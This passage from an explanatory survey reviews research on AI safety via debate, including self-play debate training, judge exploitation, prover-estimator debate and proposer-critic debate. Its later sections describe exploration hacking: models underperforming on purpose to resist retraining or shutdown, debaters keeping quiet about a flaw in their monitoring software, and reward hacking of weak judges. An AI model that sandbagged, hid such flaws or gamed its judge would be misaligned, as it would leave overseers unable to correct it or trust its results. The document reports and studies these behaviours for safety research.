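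Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a clearer result for the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 2,574 speeches from the debates of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was poorly calibrated and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

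In the self-play stage, one of the two copies wrote two versions of its speech at each turn. Two turns produced four finished debates, and the score of each speech was the judge's average confidence in that side over the debates containing it. Training then pushed the model towards the better version, and harder when the gap was larger. If the two versions scored r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring the first was

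1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

If one speech left the judge 70% confident and another left it 50% confident, the first would be preferred with a probability of about 80%. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 such pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The training did not need the correct answers to the questions.

The fully trained model won 82.5% of its matches against the version that had only learned from transcripts. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher after self-play training than before (p < 10⁻⁶). The researchers compared this with three forms of consultancy, in which a consultant trained in the same way tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

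| What the judge saw | Accuracy, averaged over training | Trend as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 77% | Up 4 points |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% | No clear trend |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% | No clear trend |
| One consultant | 68% | No clear trend |

Debate did only two points better than presenting two consultants side by side, even though the consultants never answered each other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts. Most of debate's benefit came from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers.

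### Which side gained from the training

In consultancy, the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before self-play training and 50% after. If accuracy stayed at 68%, honest consultants went from convincing the judge roughly 54% of the time to 68%, and dishonest ones from roughly 18% to 32%. By this estimate, training nearly doubled the success rate of dishonest consultants, but accuracy didn't change because honest consultants gained the same 14 points.

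In debate, the 4-point rise in accuracy means that the honest side gained more than the dishonest side from the same training. If reluctance to lie had been keeping accuracy high, we'd have expected training to lower it. But the comparison starts after the supervised stage, when Llama had already trained on hundreds of debates in which people and GPT-4-Turbo defended whichever answer they were assigned. That stage could have removed any habit of conceding before the comparison began. The rise is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding skill to debaters who already argue both sides than about the effect of removing reluctance. Measuring accuracy with the original chat model as the debater would help separate the two.

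After the supervised stage, the researchers let the model choose which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of the debates on questions where the model had chosen correctly. Where the model had preferred the wrong answer, the honest debater had to defend the answer the model would not have picked, and the judge was still right in 65.7% of the debates. Accuracy rose with training on both groups. The model's choice is only a rough measure of its belief, but these debates gave the judge more than the model's opinion, which alone would have been right 66% of the time.

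The trained debaters also seem to have learned more than how to please one judge. They quoted 96% more words from the story than before self-play training. The trained consultant quoted 70% less (a barely significant change), and 98% of the quotes in its second speech were repeated from its first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the same debaters almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that many of their gains came from quirks of the judge they trained against.

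These debaters were far weaker than their judge apart from their access to the story, and two rounds of training put little optimization pressure on them. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still find strategies that confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments.

The tournament also suggests how quickly training opens a skill gap. By the Elo formula, 77% accuracy in self-play corresponds to a truth advantage of about 210 points, and the fully trained model's 82.5% win rate against its earlier version corresponds to a lead of about 269. If the fully trained model lied and the earlier version told the truth, the liar would be 59 points ahead and the judge would be right about 42% of the time. This estimate is probably too low because of how the tournament scored matches. A model won if the judge's confidence in it, averaged over both sides of a question, was above 50%,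 and averaging lets the better debater win more consistently than in single debates. A rough correction puts accuracy near 50%. Either way, two extra rounds of training could give a lying model enough skill to roughly cancel the advantage its earlier version gets from arguing for the truth.

### Training against a weaker judge

Radhakrishnan's judge came from the same family of models as the debaters, and Arnesen's was stronger than they were. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, and a weak judge makes more mistakes that debaters can exploit. Recent training experiments have moved to weaker judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses rewards from a weaker model that is not updated during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model instead of a person rates the outputs. *Reward hacking* means earning a high rating without doing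 the task well.

Carro and colleagues describe this result as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. They consider judge exploitation an unsolved problem.

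In self-play, both copies of the model can use a trick that works for either answer, so the trick pulls the judge's accuracy towards 50%. If such tricks decide 30% of the debates, and the judge is right in half of those and 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 71%. The dishonest side benefits more from the trick because it has less evidence to use. A frozen judge can't learn to recognise the trick, but a judge that trains alongside the debaters can if it has questions with known answers.

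### A protocol the models never learned to play

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which an honest prover can provably beat an estimator of any size if the prover's argument is stable. Copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters played both roles on the reading test, and a stronger model judged the last subclaim of each debate.

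The estimator was trained to minimise the *Brier score*, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave that a subclaim was true, and *y* is 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. An estimator that always gave 50% would score 0.25. The prover was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. Over up to 100 rounds, the estimator learned from every round and the prover from every fifth, so the prover had about 20 updates.

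Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated between rounds. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a transcript from the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept its probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

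Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and the way models learn. The theorem assumes a well-calibrated estimator, stable arguments, debaters that find their best replies, and reliable final rulings. None of these held in the experiment, and the failures compounded. Incoherent subclaims made the final rulings noisy, so the estimator learned little from them, and the prover then had no consistent errors to exploit. They argue that the problem is structural, not a result of the experiment's small scale.

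Guan and Hou's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Their prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show that the protocol's incentives lead trained debaters to bad strategies. They list the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of direct training in how to split a claim as likely causes. They also didn't test any deliberately obfuscated arguments. They do show that the right rewards aren't enough when the players are too weak to respond to them, as Lechner and colleagues' work on learning through debate would lead us to expect.

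### Rewards for answers that nobody has to lie about

Another way to deal with a debater that is reluctant to lie is to stop assigning sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let one copy of a model, the proposer, write and defend its own solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Neither can switch sides afterwards, but neither has to defend a verdict it believes is false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers treat the judge's decision as a label that a developer could use as a reward, but they tested only the labels and didn't train a model on them.

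They compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer has no critic, on 976 programming problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem, unlike in the reading test. They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

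| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
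| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences are not significant, and with a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's lead shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's score at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Debate therefore improved on a judge who saw only the solution by roughly as much as the critic outscored that judge. In the other two pairings, the critic scored almost no higher than that judge.

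The judges in those two pairings also checked less of the work themselves when a critic was present. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge verified the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It summarised what the critic said instead. Adding a critic can therefore make a weak judge less careful, which is a risk if the critic is dishonest.

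Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they did with consultancy. Accepting an incorrect solution is the more important error to avoid in training, because it teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in these pairings and did not significantly change the scores.

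Neither model argues against its own judgement here, so reluctance to lie can't inflate these results, but they also don't show how the judge would do against a critic trying to deceive it. The critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object to a wrong solution, so the judge heard two models agreeing on an error. Training could make this worse if developers rewarded each model for ending up on the winning side. Both models can win the same debate, so the proposer and critic would have a reason to agree on whatever the judge was likely to accept.

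### Debaters that hold back during training

Reinforcement learning gradually removes ordinary reluctance because the model sometimes argues in earnest and is rewarded for it. A model that could predict this effect could deliberately prevent it by never trying the behaviour that would be reinforced. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Training alone can't correct this kind of withheld effort, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries.

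*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on ruling it out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The case rests on four claims.

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better.
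2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
4. The company's setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

If the agent is exploration hacking, the first claim is false, which leaves the second unsupported. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that never use certain good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. Suppose the agent has noticed a flaw in the software that monitors it, and pointing out the flaw would win some debates. If both copies keep quiet about it, neither is at a disadvantage, so comparing their win rates wouldn't reveal that they are holding back. The agent may also be withholding its best lies, in which case accuracy would be misleadingly high in training and the lies could appear later.

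Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. One idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts at each argument, which sets a minimum for how well the trained model should be able to do. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to get these guarantees, and they expect to need new methods for looking inside models. They prefer this problem to detecting scheming because whether a model could be earning more reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

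There is now some evidence on whether models can do this. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. One version wrote subtly broken code whenever a programming task contained a sign that a safety team was testing it. It passed about 20% of the test cases on those tasks and about 65% on the others. After enough training to underperform, reinforcement learning did not restore the hidden ability, and the model still performed normally on other tasks.

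Instructions alone didn't have this effect. On another set of programming tasks, a model that Jang and colleagues had told to underperform returned to full performance within 100 training steps, while one trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500. This supports the expectation that shallow reluctance, such as a debater's habit of conceding, would wear off under training.

Models resisted training best when they followed one fixed rule. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. Finely graded rewards made resistance harder because different attempts then scored slightly differently. Debate training often uses the judge's confidence as the reward, which is finely graded, so a debater would probably find it hard to keep arguing badly throughout. Avoiding a single argument while otherwise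 debating well would be easier to sustain, since the reward would still rise. Jang and colleagues' definition includes this kind of resistance, but they tested models that underperformed on whole tasks, and none of the tasks was a debate.

They also checked whether leading models deliberately do worse without special training. In tests where high scores would supposedly lead to shutdown or retraining, models told only that they were in training mostly answered honestly, or held back because they thought the information was dangerous. With more information and an explicit strategy, some deliberately did worse to avoid being changed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45, though these drops also include answers withheld for safety reasons.

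When twelve models could instead discover the information in files, a judge model classified 23.3% of runs (about 56 of 240) as exploration hacking with the fullest information and 17.9% (about 43 of 240) with the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't exploration hack spontaneously, and that many reason about their training without acting on it. The 17.9% rate makes that conclusion less reassuring, although a few models accounted for much of the behaviour and the files supplied the motive. The study also measured only reasoning and single answers, so it doesn't show whether any of these models could keep up the behaviour through a real training run.

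Another model could easily identify the deliberately trained models from their final outputs alone, which on the programming tasks were the code and a short justification. Small random changes to their weights partly restored the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on examples of good work recovered it within about 100 steps, and for the programming tasks those examples came from a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. A developer might similarly use transcripts from a weaker, trusted debater to draw out arguments that a stronger one is withholding. That would reach only arguments the weaker debater could make, and it might work less well on a model that had learned to hold back on its own than on one that researchers had trained to do so.
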